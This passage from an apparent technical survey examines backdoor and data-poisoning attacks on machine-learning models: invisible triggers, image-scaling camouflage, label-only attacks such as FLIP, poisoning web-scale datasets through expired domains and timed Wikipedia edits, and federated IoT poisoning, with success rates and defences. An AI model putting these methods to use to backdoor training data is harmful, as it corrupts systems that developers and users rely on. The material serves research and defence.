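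Much of this is due to the altered images that are correctly labelled. When Nguyen and Tran trained a network without the images carrying another image's trigger, each trigger worked on almost any picture, and Neural Cleanse gave the network an anomaly index of 9.43, far above its threshold of 2. Neural Cleanse also flagged WaNet when it was trained without its noise mode.

ISSBA has no such images, and despite its name, its triggers are not always specific to one sample. Noise made for a different picture activated the backdoor 23.3% of the time on ImageNet and 98.1% of the time on faces. The researchers suggest that faces are alike enough for the noise to carry over from one to another. In one of their face-recognition networks, Neural Cleanse gave ISSBA a higher anomaly index than the two patch attacks. The pattern it reconstructed was meaningless, however, so a defender would have known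 that something was wrong but not what the trigger was.

Spectral signatures also failed against WaNet. On CIFAR-10, the scores of 1,172 warped images overlapped completely with those of 5,000 clean ones.

### The wrong label is still there

None of these defences checks whether an image matches its label, which is where the attacks are weakest. The ISSBA experiment on ImageNet used 100,000 training images, 500 per class. A 10% poisoning rate adds the target label to about 10,000 images, so about 95% of the target class is mislabelled. Anyone who looked through those images would see the problem immediately. ISSBA still succeeded more than 95% of the time at a 2% poisoning rate, but about 80% of the target class would still be mislabelled. For WaNet on CIFAR-10, nearly half of the target class is mislabelled.

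An invisible trigger makes the curator's next step harder, because a slightly warped image of a truck labelled "bird" looks like an honest mistake and shows no pattern to search for. But a curator can spot a wrong label without seeing the trigger, which is why the defence LABOR can also remove WaNet and ISSBA samples.

### Image scaling hides the label as well

Image-scaling camouflage addresses this weakness by hiding the mismatch between picture and label. Networks accept images of a fixed size, such as 224 × 224 pixels, so the training software first shrinks larger photographs. Common shrinking methods rely mostly on a few pixels. The simplest one, nearest-neighbour scaling, turns a 448 × 448 image into a 112 × 112 one by keeping one pixel from each block of 16. An attacker who changes only those pixels controls the whole small picture but leaves about 94% of the large one unchanged.

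*Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (Quiring and Rieck, 2020) found that image scaling can hide triggers, and that the resulting backdoors work as well as ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues pointed out in their review that an attacker who uses this method doesn't need to control the labelling. An honest annotator can look at the full-size photograph, see the company's administrator and label it "administrator". When the photograph is shrunk for the network, it becomes a picture of a different person wearing the trigger glasses, with the same label.

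Each such image worked for only one input size, so an attacker who did not know the victim's choice needed a separate set of images for every likely size. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning*, hid several pictures in one. Shrinking an image $A$ to size $j$ amounts to multiplying it by two fixed matrices,

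$$\text{Scale}_j(A)=L_j\,A\,R_j.$$

If $S$ is the innocent photograph and $T_1,\dots,T_k$ are the hidden pictures, OmClic looks for the image that minimises

$$\|A-S\|_2+\sum_{j=1}^{k}\|\text{Scale}_j(A)-T_j\|_2,$$

with every pixel value between 0 and 255. The first term keeps the large image close to the photograph, and the others make each shrunken version match its hidden picture.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 4,921 photographs of 60 well-known people. They stamped a blue square on pictures of the other 59 people and hid the stamped pictures in photographs of the target person. With 59 poisoned images, the backdoor worked every time at all three input sizes they had prepared for (96, 112 and 224 pixels). At the largest size, accuracy on clean images was 95.8%, compared with 95.7% without poisoning. With 30 poisoned images, or 0.61% of the training set, the backdoor worked 95.4%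 of the time.

They also built a partial backdoor from 50 camouflaged images of one source person and 10 cover samples. It worked on 97.2% of triggered images of that person and 1.7% of triggered images of other people. The cover samples needed no camouflage because their labels were correct.

Wang and colleagues call the attack clean-label, and the label does match the image the annotator sees. But the network trains on a mislabelled image of a different person with the trigger, so it learns the backdoor as easily as in a dirty-label attack. The trigger can be an ordinary visible object, because only the training images have to pass inspection.

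The camouflage worked only when the victim used the same shrinking method as the attacker and one of the sizes the attacker expected. Hiding more pictures also leaves more marks. On a similarity scale where identical images score 1, face photographs of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels scored 0.91 with one hidden picture and 0.66 with three. At 448 × 448 pixels, the scores were 0.74 and 0.47.

Wang and colleagues found a defence that takes little computation: shrink each image to a random intermediate size before shrinking it to the final one. The intermediate size must not be a whole multiple of the final size. In their tests, the harmless photograph always survived and the hidden picture disappeared. *Decamouflage* (2020) instead detects individual manipulated images. A curator could also inspect the images after shrinking, when the wrong label is noticeable again.

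### What compression does to faint triggers

Most experiments feed the poisoned images straight into training. Real data sets usually go through lossy compression such as JPEG first, which saves space by discarding fine detail that people barely notice. Many imperceptible triggers consist of this kind of detail, so compression may remove them.

Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, poisoned data sets with three imperceptible triggers, compressed all the images and then trained networks on them. FTrojan changes selected frequencies of an image, and BppAttack reduces its number of colour levels. These are the success rates after compression with a neural-network codec:

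| Data | Network | FTrojan | BppAttack | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 12.5% | 44.2% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | 10.7% | 13.1% | 16.7% |
| German traffic signs | ResNet-18 | 30.6% | 42.3% | 72.3% |
| German traffic signs | MobileNetV2 | 16.1% | 22.8% | 60.8% |

WaNet held up best, probably because a bend in a sign's outline does not depend on fine detail alone. But its success rate on CIFAR-10 ranged from 16.7% to 77.6% depending on the victim's network, which a data supplier doesn't choose. Results with JPEG 2000, a conventional format, were similar for ResNet-18.

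Compression can also make the attack easier to notice. The ResNet-18 with the WaNet backdoor classified only 84.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93.6% without poisoning. The network probably confused the damaged trigger with ordinary compression errors. If compression destroys the trigger entirely, the attacker gains nothing from the thousands of mislabelled images that remain in the data.

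An attacker who expects compression can adapt the trigger. Li and colleagues used a standard feature of image formats that stores some regions in more detail than others. Giving more detail to the regions that matter for FTrojan raised its success on CIFAR-10 from 12.5% to 94.9%. However, the repaired trigger usually failed after a second round of compression, with a success rate of only 17.9% on traffic-sign images saved again as JPEGs at the default quality of 75.

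Their other method uses compression as the trigger, by storing the image in a checkerboard of sharper and slightly blurrier areas. It succeeded at least 99.9% of the time with both networks in the table. With a coarse checkerboard, the success rate was still 95.7% after saving the image at quality 75 and 79.6% at quality 50. With a finer one, the rates were 88.9% and 73.3%. The coarse pattern was easier to detect, however. A simple detector trained on examples of it had a balanced accuracy of 86.9%, compared with 71.0% for one trained on the finer pattern, where chance is 50%. The defender would need examples of the pattern to train a detector, and a detector trained on one pattern did much worse on the other.

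JPEG compression can also weaken clean-label triggers. *Checkerboard* reports that its finest pattern had a success rate below 1% on CIFAR-10 after compression at qualities of 50 to 85. A coarser version reached 94.6% at quality 75 and 52.7% at quality 50.

Visible triggers can withstand much more distortion. Strong smoothing reduced the clean accuracy of the input-aware CIFAR-10 network from 94.7% to 35.2%, but the attack still succeeded 99.7% of the time. That success rate may be inflated, because a network that can no longer recognise anything might answer "airplane" to every image. The all-to-all attack avoids this problem, because the network must recognise the class as well as the trigger. With that attack, the smoothed network had 34.8% accuracy on clean images and 35.3% attack success, so the trigger survived about as well as the picture did.

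Abbasi and colleagues describe a persistent trade-off in which less visible triggers often fail more easily under heavy augmentation and physical changes. They recommend that every evaluation should report both how invisible a trigger is and how well it survives realistic processing. Experiments from 2020 and 2021 mostly measured attack success on undamaged digital images.

Live cameras also make the attack harder, because the attacker has to alter the image after the camera records it and before the network receives it. This is easy with an uploaded photograph but not for someone standing at a face scanner. Nguyen and Tran showed 50 warped images on a screen and photographed them with a phone, and 96% still activated the WaNet backdoor. To use this method at a scanner, however, the attacker would have to hold a screen or a print in front of the camera, which is far more conspicuous than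 wearing sunglasses.

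## From 2020: bought, crowd-labelled and scraped data

Data that a developer buys or scrapes from the web go through several stages before they reach a training set, and different people can poison them at each stage.

| Stage | Who can interfere | What they can change | What the buyer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Photographers, app users, website owners, owners of connected devices | The input, and the label if they supply one | Look at samples and compare suppliers |
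| Labelling | Paid annotators, the company that employs them, or the owner of a model that produces the labels | The label | Have other people relabel a random sample |
| Merging | The data curator's staff | Inputs, labels and the choice of samples | Compare the merged set with the original deliveries |
| Hosting | The owner of the website, including anyone who buys an expired domain | The input, and sometimes the text beside it | Compare each file with a trusted record |
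| Download and resizing | Authors of the download software | Inputs and labels | Repeat the comparison, and look at images after resizing |

A contractor who collects and labels the data can supply both the trigger and the wrong label, and so can an employee who merges the deliveries. Two people with partial access can also cooperate. For example, one uploads photographs of strangers in purple sunglasses, and an accomplice at the labelling company labels them all with the same employee's name.

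Several attacks have planted backdoors by changing only the labels. An annotator working alone can't add a trigger, such as sunglasses, to the images, so most of these attacks choose a trigger that some of the images already contain. According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), companies commonly regard outsourced labelling as safe because they collect the images themselves and expect a few wrong labels to do little harm.

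### Backdoors from labels alone

Flipping labels is an old form of poisoning. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes experiments from 2011 in which Biggio and colleagues used false labels to mislead support vector machines, a simpler kind of classifier. They aimed to cause errors in general and used no trigger.

*Clean-Image Backdoor* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to plant a backdoor in multi-label models, which list every object they detect in a picture. The trigger is a combination of ordinary objects, such as a person, a car and a traffic light. The annotator finds the training pictures that show all three and leaves "traffic light" off their labels. The trained model then tends to miss traffic lights when a person and a car are also in view. The same method can make a model list a truck that isn't there, or label a car as a truck.

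The attack works because these models learn which objects tend to appear together. AI Singapore's plain-language account of the work, *Clean-image Backdoor*, gives the example of a model that becomes more confident a picture contains cars once it has recognised a traffic light and a pedestrian. The false labels teach the attacked model a misleading association of the same kind.

On MS-COCO, a photograph collection with 80 kinds of object, the attackers changed the labels of 1.5% of the training images. Traffic lights then disappeared from the model's answer for 89.1% or 96.1% of the triggered test images, depending on the network. On two smaller collections, they used "person" and "car" as the trigger, changed 5% of the labels and made the car disappear in 85.0–93.8% of cases. Chen, Lou and colleagues counted only pictures that a clean model had handled correctly, which excluded the 9–37%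 of triggered pictures on which the clean models already made the same mistake.

Short combinations worked better than long ones. If the trigger consists of six objects, the training set also contains many correctly labelled pictures with four or five of them, and these partly cancel the false association. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* argues that the attacker cannot add such a trigger to an existing picture and has to rely on scenes that contain the right objects. This seriously limits an attacker who wants to upload one particular photograph, but it matters less in front of a street camera, where a person can stand next to a car.

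**A pattern that occurs by chance.** *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* extends the idea to ordinary classifiers, which give each image one label. It scores every training image by the nine pixels in its bottom right corner:

$$g(X)=\sum_{i=1}^{3}\;\sum_{a,b=1}^{3}K_{a,b}\,X^{i}_{a,b}.$$

Here $X^{i}_{a,b}$ is the brightness of one of those pixels in colour channel $i$, and $K$ is a grid of nine random weights. The attacker gives the target label to the 5% of images with the highest scores. These images are unedited, and their corners fit the pattern by chance.

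To use the backdoor, the attacker takes any image and raises its score above the threshold. If the threshold is 4 and the image scores 1.5, the attacker can raise the score above 4 by slightly brightening the pixels with positive weights and darkening those with negative weights.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet20 network gave the target label to 89.9% of test images that naturally scored above the threshold, but to only 48.2% of images edited to do so. For a small vision transformer, the rates were 62.7% and 39.1%. The edits had to be faint enough to escape notice, which probably explains much of the gap. The researchers expect that heavy augmentation (random changes to the images during training) would disrupt the pattern.

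**FLIP.** The attacks above depend on finding a suitable trigger in the data. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, let the attacker choose the trigger first, even if no training image contains it. Their attack, FLIP, has three steps:

1. The attacker trains several "expert" models on ordinary dirty-label data, with stamped images and false labels, and records their parameters during training.
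2. The attacker searches for labels that would make a model trained on the *unstamped* images change its parameters in nearly the same way.
3. The search produces mixed labels, such as part "truck" and part "deer". The attacker picks the images on which a wrong class beats the true one by the widest margin and gives them that wrong label.

The search in the second step minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{\|\theta_{k+1}-\phi_{k+1}\|^2}{\|\theta_{k+1}-\theta_k\|^2}.$$

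Both training steps start from the recorded parameters $\theta_k$. The expert's step uses the stamped images and ends at $\theta_{k+1}$, and the other uses clean images with the candidate labels and ends at $\phi_{k+1}$. If the expert's step has length 5 and the two endpoints are a distance of 1 apart, the loss is 1/25, or 0.04. If the loss were zero at every step, training on the false labels would reproduce the expert exactly, including its backdoor.

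Images of trucks labelled "deer" can teach a network to react to a trigger pattern that appears in none of its training images. The calculation in section 2 suggests why. Training adds the representation of each image to the weights for its label, so a well-chosen set of ordinary images may add up to roughly what the trigger would have contributed. Jha and colleagues needed about ten times as many false labels when they simply picked the images whose pixels most resembled the trigger.

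They tested three triggers on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-32 network, trying to turn trucks into deer. The table gives the attack success rates, with clean accuracy for the wave pattern in the last column:

| False labels | Share of training set | Faint wave pattern | Patches in all four corners | Three altered pixels | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.4% |
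| 300 | 0.6% | 54.9% | 95.3% | 6.0% | 92.1% |
| 500 | 1% | 87.2% | 99.6% | 10.8% | 91.7% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 99.4% | 99.5% | 21.2% | 90.7% |
| 1,500 | 3% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 29.9% | 89.9% |

The three-pixel trigger never worked well, so an attacker using FLIP cannot choose just any trigger. With 1,000 false labels and the wave pattern, the attack's success rate also fell to 48.0% on a VGG network and to 56.0% on Tiny-ImageNet, a larger photograph collection.

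The labels can also come from a model. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of an existing "teacher". Researchers had considered this a defence, because the student is trained only on clean images. In one test by Jha and colleagues, an ordinary backdoor attack succeeded 99.9% of the time on the teacher but only 0.2% of the time on its student. A version of FLIP designed for distillation did pass the backdoor on, partly because a teacher can return any mixture of classes as a label.

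### How noticeable false labels are

Label-only attacks have a weakness that the white-square attack does not. A trigger that occurs naturally in the training images also occurs in clean test images, which the network then misclassifies. In the corner-pixel attack, about 500 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images should score above the threshold, and roughly 450 of them belong to classes other than the target. At a success rate of 89.9%, the network would misclassify about 400 of these, lowering its accuracy by about four percentage points.

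In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this drawback by looking for a feature that is rare, easy to learn and unrelated to the classes. They trained one network to generate images with and without such a feature, and another to tell the two versions apart. In one example, the feature is the background colour. The attacker relabels the images in which the feature is clearest, and later uses the first network to add the feature to other images.

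With 0.5% of the labels changed, the attack succeeded 92.1% of the time on average across six data sets, and clean accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points. The attacker still has to alter a digital image before the victim's model receives it, as with WaNet.

Xu and colleagues also report that FLIP depends heavily on knowing the victim's type of network and fails on handwritten digits and traffic signs. Jha and colleagues had found it fairly robust, with labels designed for a ResNet-32 giving 98% success on a ResNet-18, although only 40% when the victim adapted a large pretrained vision transformer. The disagreement probably comes partly from the tests, because Xu and colleagues counted images from every class, while Jha and colleagues mostly attacked images of trucks and found FLIP weaker when they included the other classes.

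When Xu and colleagues repeated the multi-label attack on one of the smaller collections, average precision was 91.8% over all classes but 74.8% for the source class. A buyer with an honestly labelled test set could spot that difference by checking each class separately.

Looking at the images may be simpler still. Dey and Islam found that 1,209 of FLIP's 1,500 false labels were "deer". CIFAR-10 has 5,000 real deer, so nearly one in five images with that label would be wrong. Someone who opened twenty of them would expect to see about four mistakes, mostly trucks. In the dog-to-cat version, 1,499 of the 1,500 false labels were "cat", but a dog labelled "cat" looks more like an honest error.

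The buyer can also automate the check, since the images are unaltered. Dey and Islam used a public image model that had not been trained on the suspect labels, and deleted images that resembled another class more than the one they were labelled as. This removed about 3,000 of the 50,000 images and reduced the success of the truck-to-deer attack from 99.7% to 0.2%. On three pairs of similar classes, such as dogs and cats, about a quarter of the attack remained. For multi-label models, *Defending against Clean-Image Backdoor Attack in Multi-Label Classification* (2024) proposes a defence based on how a network's weights converge during training.

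**How many labels an annotator controls.** Jha and colleagues argue that colluding workers on a crowdsourcing platform could easily plant false labels unnoticed, because honest workers make many mistakes too. Their experiments, however, let the attacker change whichever labels FLIP selects. Real platforms can give each image to several randomly chosen workers and take a majority vote. If a share $q$ of the workers collude and three people label each image, the colluders win the vote with probability

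$$3q^2(1-q)+q^3.$$

For $q=0.1$ this is 2.8%, compared with 10% if only one person labels each image. The colluders would therefore control about 1,400 labels on CIFAR-10, but could not choose which ones. They would control the labels of about 28 of the 1,000 images that FLIP selects.

Other attacks need less control. Xu and colleagues' method still succeeded 90.3% of the time on CIFAR-10 when the attacker had access to only a tenth of the training data. If one worker in ten colluded, together they would have about that share without voting, and less than a third of it with voting. A dishonest labelling company can ignore the vote because it reports the result. Label-only attacks are therefore a more plausible threat from the company, or from someone with access to its systems, than from a handful of its workers.

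### Pictures that change after someone has labelled them

Most web-scale image data takes its captions from the web pages where the images appeared, instead of being labelled by hand. The data set is often only a list of web addresses and captions, so everyone who uses it has to download the images again. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an outsider can cheaply take control of some of these images.

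The owner of a web domain only rents it. When the rental lapses, anyone can register the name and return a new picture at every old address, while the caption in the data set stays the same. Carlini and colleagues looked up all the domains in ten data sets in 2022 and calculated how many images an attacker could control for $1,000:

| Data set | Images | Share on expired domains | Share available for $1,000 | Approximate number of images |
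|---|---|---|---|---|
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,000 |
| VGG Face | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% | 4,400 |
| FaceScrub | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 |

An attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, for $60 a year. Older data sets were generally more exposed, but even COYO-700M had expired domains on the day of its release, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it.

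The attack affects only people who download the data after the domain changes hands. To find out how many do, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each data set and recorded the requests, returning an error message instead of images. In six months they identified more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

Someone who buys a domain controls the pictures on it but not their captions. They can still carry out a dirty-label attack by choosing a domain whose captions suit it. For example, they could look for pictures captioned "speed limit sign" and replace them with pictures of stop signs that have a yellow sticker. Every later download would then contain mislabelled images with the sticker as a trigger.

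Face collections suit this method especially well because the label is a person's name. In the 2017 experiments, 57 photographs were enough to plant a backdoor triggered by purple sunglasses. An attacker with $1,000 could control about 610 images in FaceScrub, but the attack needs enough images of one person, and those 610 are probably spread over many people.

Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the data, and trained an image-and-text model on that copy. The attack made the model misclassify one particular picture in 60% of cases. In a second test, it made a safety filter treat a chosen picture as unsafe in over 90% of cases. The researchers did not test a trigger, so this is targeted poisoning as defined in section 1. The results confirm that mismatched pictures and captions can influence a model at this scale, but not that a sticker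 or a pair of glasses would work as a trigger on new images.

**Timed edits.** Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers often remove vandalism within minutes. Developers, however, train on copies of the whole encyclopedia, which Wikipedia made on the 1st and 20th of each month. If a false edit is present when a copy is made, it stays in that copy even if someone corrects the article an hour later.

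The copying software went through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady speed. Carlini and colleagues could therefore estimate when it would reach a given article:

$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}}),$$

where $t_0$ is the start of the new copy and the terms in brackets give the article's delay last time. If the software reached an article five hours after the start of the previous copy, the attacker would make the edit a little less than five hours after the start of the next one. The predictions were usually correct to within about 30 minutes.

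They used the timing errors and the speed of past corrections to estimate that false edits could reach 6.5% of English articles. For the other languages they studied, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. These figures assume that nobody blocks the attacker, which is unrealistic for edits on this scale. Most uses of Wikipedia also involve plain text without labels, so a timed edit is usually not a dirty-label attack. It could be one if a data set takes pictures and captions from the articles, since an editor can change both.

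The main remedy for expired domains is a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if the file is altered. The publisher lists the hash of every image, and the download software discards images that no longer match. Six of the data sets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual 12M, now come with hashes. Carlini and colleagues also added the check as an option to img2dataset, the most popular download tool. However, three large collections published after the first version of their paper had no hashes.

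A strict check also throws away many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million pictures in the 2018 collection CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million had their original hash. Websites had resized or recompressed most of the rest. A more tolerant comparison would keep those images, but an attacker could design a poisoned picture to pass it. Hashes also don't help if a picture was already poisoned when the publisher computed them.

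Carlini and colleagues recommended copying Wikipedia articles in random order, or holding each copy back for a day so that trusted editors could correct it. They estimated that editors would catch 90% of malicious edits within a day, compared with 50% within five minutes. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem.

They also searched for signs that someone had already used expired domains in this way. In CC3M they found one domain with a new owner and new pictures, but the owner was showing advertisements. They found no such domain in LAION-400M.

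### What companies report

For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, most of them in fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare and finance. Asked which attack would hurt them most, ten chose poisoning, four chose backdoors and none chose an attack on the machine-learning supply chain. This is a little odd, since bought data and models are an obvious route for both poisoning and backdoors. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer about their defences, 22 said they lacked the right tools.

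In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. About 17% said yes, but only five people described a recognisable attack on machine learning, and only two of those cases were poisoning.

One of the two is close to dirty-label poisoning. Employees of a partner company, whose job was to label training data, felt threatened by automation and would "either stall or sabotage the labeling effort". So some annotators have both the access and a motive to give false labels. However, the sabotage harmed the models in general, and the respondent mentioned no backdoor trigger.

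Another respondent described a malware detector that got worse because a badly configured filter had made one family of malicious programs too common in its training data. The problem looked like poisoning. Poor labelling can be just as hard to distinguish from poisoning. Chen, Lou and colleagues cite an estimate that 30% of the labels in Google's data set of emotions are wrong, and many deliberate errors could go unnoticed among them.

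Many practitioners in the 2022 survey considered poisoning irrelevant to them. The most common reason, given by 14 of them, was that outsiders have no access to their training data. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), a larger survey, compared researchers' assumptions with the answers of 271 practitioners. Grosse and colleagues found that backdoor attacks are possible in practice, but that researchers often assume the attacker can alter an unrealistically large share of the data. As an illustration, the paper describes a company where an attacker can reach 1% of the data.

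That limit would rule out the main WaNet and ISSBA experiments, which mislabelled 10% of the training images, but not the sunglasses attack of 2017, which poisoned about 0.01%, or the attack by Xu and colleagues, which used 0.5% false labels. The survey's researchers also point out that it gives only a first idea of the risk from public access. A labelling contractor has legitimate access and may handle an entire data set.

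None of this evidence includes a publicly confirmed dirty-label backdoor in a deployed product. Carlini and colleagues also knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale data set. Their search of two image collections is the most direct evidence that no such attack had happened, but it covered only expired domains. The surveys are weaker evidence, because they date from 2023 or earlier and a company can report only the attacks it notices. A backdoor that leaves accuracy almost unchanged would be easy to miss, especially for the many companies without tools to look for one.

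## From 2020: data collected by IoT devices

Data from connected devices, known together as the Internet of Things (IoT), often reach a training set without anyone looking at them, whereas someone at least handles the data that a contractor sells. IoT devices include cameras, microphones, smart plugs, weather stations and the gateways that link them to the internet. They run unattended, and Nguyen, Marchal and colleagues (2018), in *DÏoT*, blame their weak security on manufacturers that rush products to market. Many devices also lack automatic updates, so a flaw can stay open long after it is discovered.

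An attacker who takes over a device controls the inputs it supplies. A dirty-label attack also needs a wrong label, which can come from three places:

| Where the label comes from | Example | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| The user or the device | A phone keyboard learns to predict the next word from what its owner types | Control of the device or its data |
| An annotator, at a later stage | A company labels pictures from street cameras | A dishonest annotator, or camouflage that hides the real content |
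| The system's own assumption | A gateway treats whatever traffic it records as normal | A way to get attack traffic recorded without raising an alarm |

*Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection System* (2021) points out that labels are easy to change when they stay on the device. The attack is much harder when an honest annotator labels the data. If someone puts a yellow sticker on a stop sign in front of a street camera, the annotator will still label the picture "stop sign". This adds a cover sample to the training set, which weakens a universal backdoor.

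The system's own assumption is the most distinctive case, because nobody has to write a false label at all.

### Attack traffic that a gateway learns as normal

DÏoT detects infected devices in homes. A security gateway, which also serves as the home's Wi-Fi router, monitors the traffic of every device. DÏoT trains one model for each device type, since a smart plug behaves very differently from a camera.

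The model converts each data packet into a symbol based on seven features, such as its direction, its length and the time since the previous packet. It then estimates how likely each symbol $s_i$ is after the $k$ symbols before it:

$$p_i = P(s_i \mid s_{i-k},\ldots,s_{i-1}).$$

A packet counts as anomalous if $p_i$ is below 0.01, and the gateway raises an alarm when too many packets in a window of consecutive packets are anomalous. In tests with Mirai, a program that infects IoT devices and uses them to flood websites with traffic, DÏoT detected 95.6% of attacks. It raised no false alarms in a real smart home.

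DÏoT needs no labelled data. It assumes that new devices are not yet infected, so their early traffic is legitimate. That assumption no longer protects the system when it retrains on later traffic, and the DÏoT paper already named poisoning as a risk at that stage.

Two years later, some of the same researchers carried out such an attack. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System*, assume an attacker who controls some IoT devices but none of the gateways:

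1. The attacker infects devices of one type in a number of homes.
2. Each infected device mixes some attack traffic into its normal traffic, preferably at busy times, and keeps the amount too small to raise an alarm.
3. The gateway records both kinds of traffic as normal and trains its local model on them.
4. A central server averages the models from all the gateways and sends the result back to every home.
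5. After a few rounds, gateways everywhere accept that kind of attack traffic, including in homes where the attacker had no device.

The experimenters used traffic from 46 real devices, grouped into 24 types, and recordings of 13 kinds of Mirai activity. They divided the normal traffic among simulated gateways, giving each about 3,000 packets, or roughly two hours of traffic.

They describe the amount of poison by the poisoned data rate,

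$$\text{PDR} = \frac{|D_A|}{|D|},$$

where $D_A$ is the attack traffic and $D$ the normal traffic at an affected gateway. This differs from the poisoning rate used elsewhere, which divides by all the data. A PDR of 20% means 600 attack packets beside 3,000 normal ones, so attack traffic makes up 16.7% of that gateway's training data.

| Defence at the server | Homes with an infected device | PDR | Attack traffic accepted as normal |
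|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 35% | 100% |
| Sorting the models into two groups and discarding the smaller | 25% | 20% | 100% after three rounds |
| The same | 25% | 30% | Defence removed the poisoned models |
| Limiting the size of updates and adding noise | 25% | 20% | 100% after four rounds |

The "small amounts" of malicious data that Nguyen and colleagues describe injecting are not very small. With 25 of 100 gateways affected and a PDR of 20%, the network trains on 15,000 attack packets and 300,000 normal ones, an overall poisoning rate of about 4.8%. The attack did not reach full success when only 5% of homes had an infected device.

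The attacker must also limit the PDR. In a separate test on five device types, DÏoT raised an alarm once attack traffic reached an average of 36.7% of normal traffic. The grouping defence caught the poisoned models at 30%, which lowers the limit further. The noise defence did not stop the attack even at its strongest setting, where the system also misclassified 5.8% of normal traffic as malicious. That would be far too many false alarms for a home system that constantly monitors every device.

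The attack works partly because DÏoT's threshold is low. The model only has to give attack packets a probability above 1%. Suppose an attack packet follows a certain sequence of packets in 5 of 100 cases in the training data. A model that matches these frequencies gives the packet a probability of 5%, five times the threshold.

DÏoT's training data have no explicit labels, but adding attack traffic to them has the same effect as mislabelling it. The system treats everything in its training data as normal, so including a packet implicitly labels it "normal", which is wrong for attack traffic. The researchers seem to agree. Their slides, *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Intrusion Detection System*, list traffic injection and changing image labels as two ways for an attacker to choose the label.

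The DÏoT attack is a clear case of implicit mislabelling, but it is a backdoor only if the malicious traffic counts as its own trigger. The model learns to accept that traffic itself, with no separate trigger like the white square in the CIFAR-10 attack. The experiments do not test whether an added signal could hide other kinds of malware.

### When the server never sees the data

Some developers pool the raw data from devices on their own servers, where they can check it like any other data set. Others use federated learning to protect privacy, as DÏoT does. In each round, the server sends the shared model to selected devices ("clients"), which train it on their own data and send back only the changes to the model.

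The server therefore cannot notice wrong labels, so the attacker has no reason to use correct ones. For this reason, *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) calls clean-label poisoning irrelevant for federated learning on phones and similar devices.

On the other hand, averaging dilutes the poison. If $G_t$ is the shared model in round $t$ and $L_i$ the model that client $i$ sends back, the server computes

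$$G_{t+1} = G_t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(L_i - G_t),$$

where $n$ is the number of clients in the round and $\eta$ a step size. With $n=10$ and $\eta=0.1$, each client's change counts for only one hundredth.

An attacker who controls the client's software can cancel this by multiplying the change by 100 before sending it. This is called model replacement. It is model tampering rather than dirty-label poisoning, although attackers usually prepare the change with mislabelled data. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) compared the two in a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants. Model replacement needed 8 malicious participants to make the backdoor work half the time, while poisoned data alone needed 400.

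### Splitting the trigger among several devices

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *DBA*, asked whether several malicious clients could plant a backdoor more effectively by dividing the trigger among themselves. Their distributed backdoor attack splits a trigger made of four small bars into four pieces. Each attacker stamps one piece on some local images and gives them the target label. No client trains on the whole trigger, but the attackers use it against the finished model.

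They compared this with a single attacker who used all four bars, keeping the total number of altered pixels about equal. In a test on handwritten digits where both attacks scaled up their updates, the split trigger still worked 89% of the time 50 rounds after the attack had ended, compared with 21% for the single attacker. When neither attack scaled its updates, the split trigger succeeded 91.55% of the time by round 30 against FoolsGold, a defence that gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble one another. The single attacker succeeded 2.91% of the time.

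These results depended on the attackers being able to take part when they wanted to. In the unscaled tests, the experimenters included every attacker in every round, whereas a real server usually picks clients at random. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with random selection and 10% malicious clients. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary trigger succeeded 58.2% of the time and the split trigger 37.8%. On a collection of handwritten characters, the rates were 65.2% for the ordinary trigger and 0.2% for the split trigger.

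A more basic problem with the original comparison was that it changed two things at once, splitting the trigger and using four attackers instead of one. In *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) separated the two in 875 training runs by adding the missing case, in which four attackers all use the whole trigger.

- Adding attackers raised the success rate in every configuration, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average.
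- Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed it by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both versions were equally well tuned.
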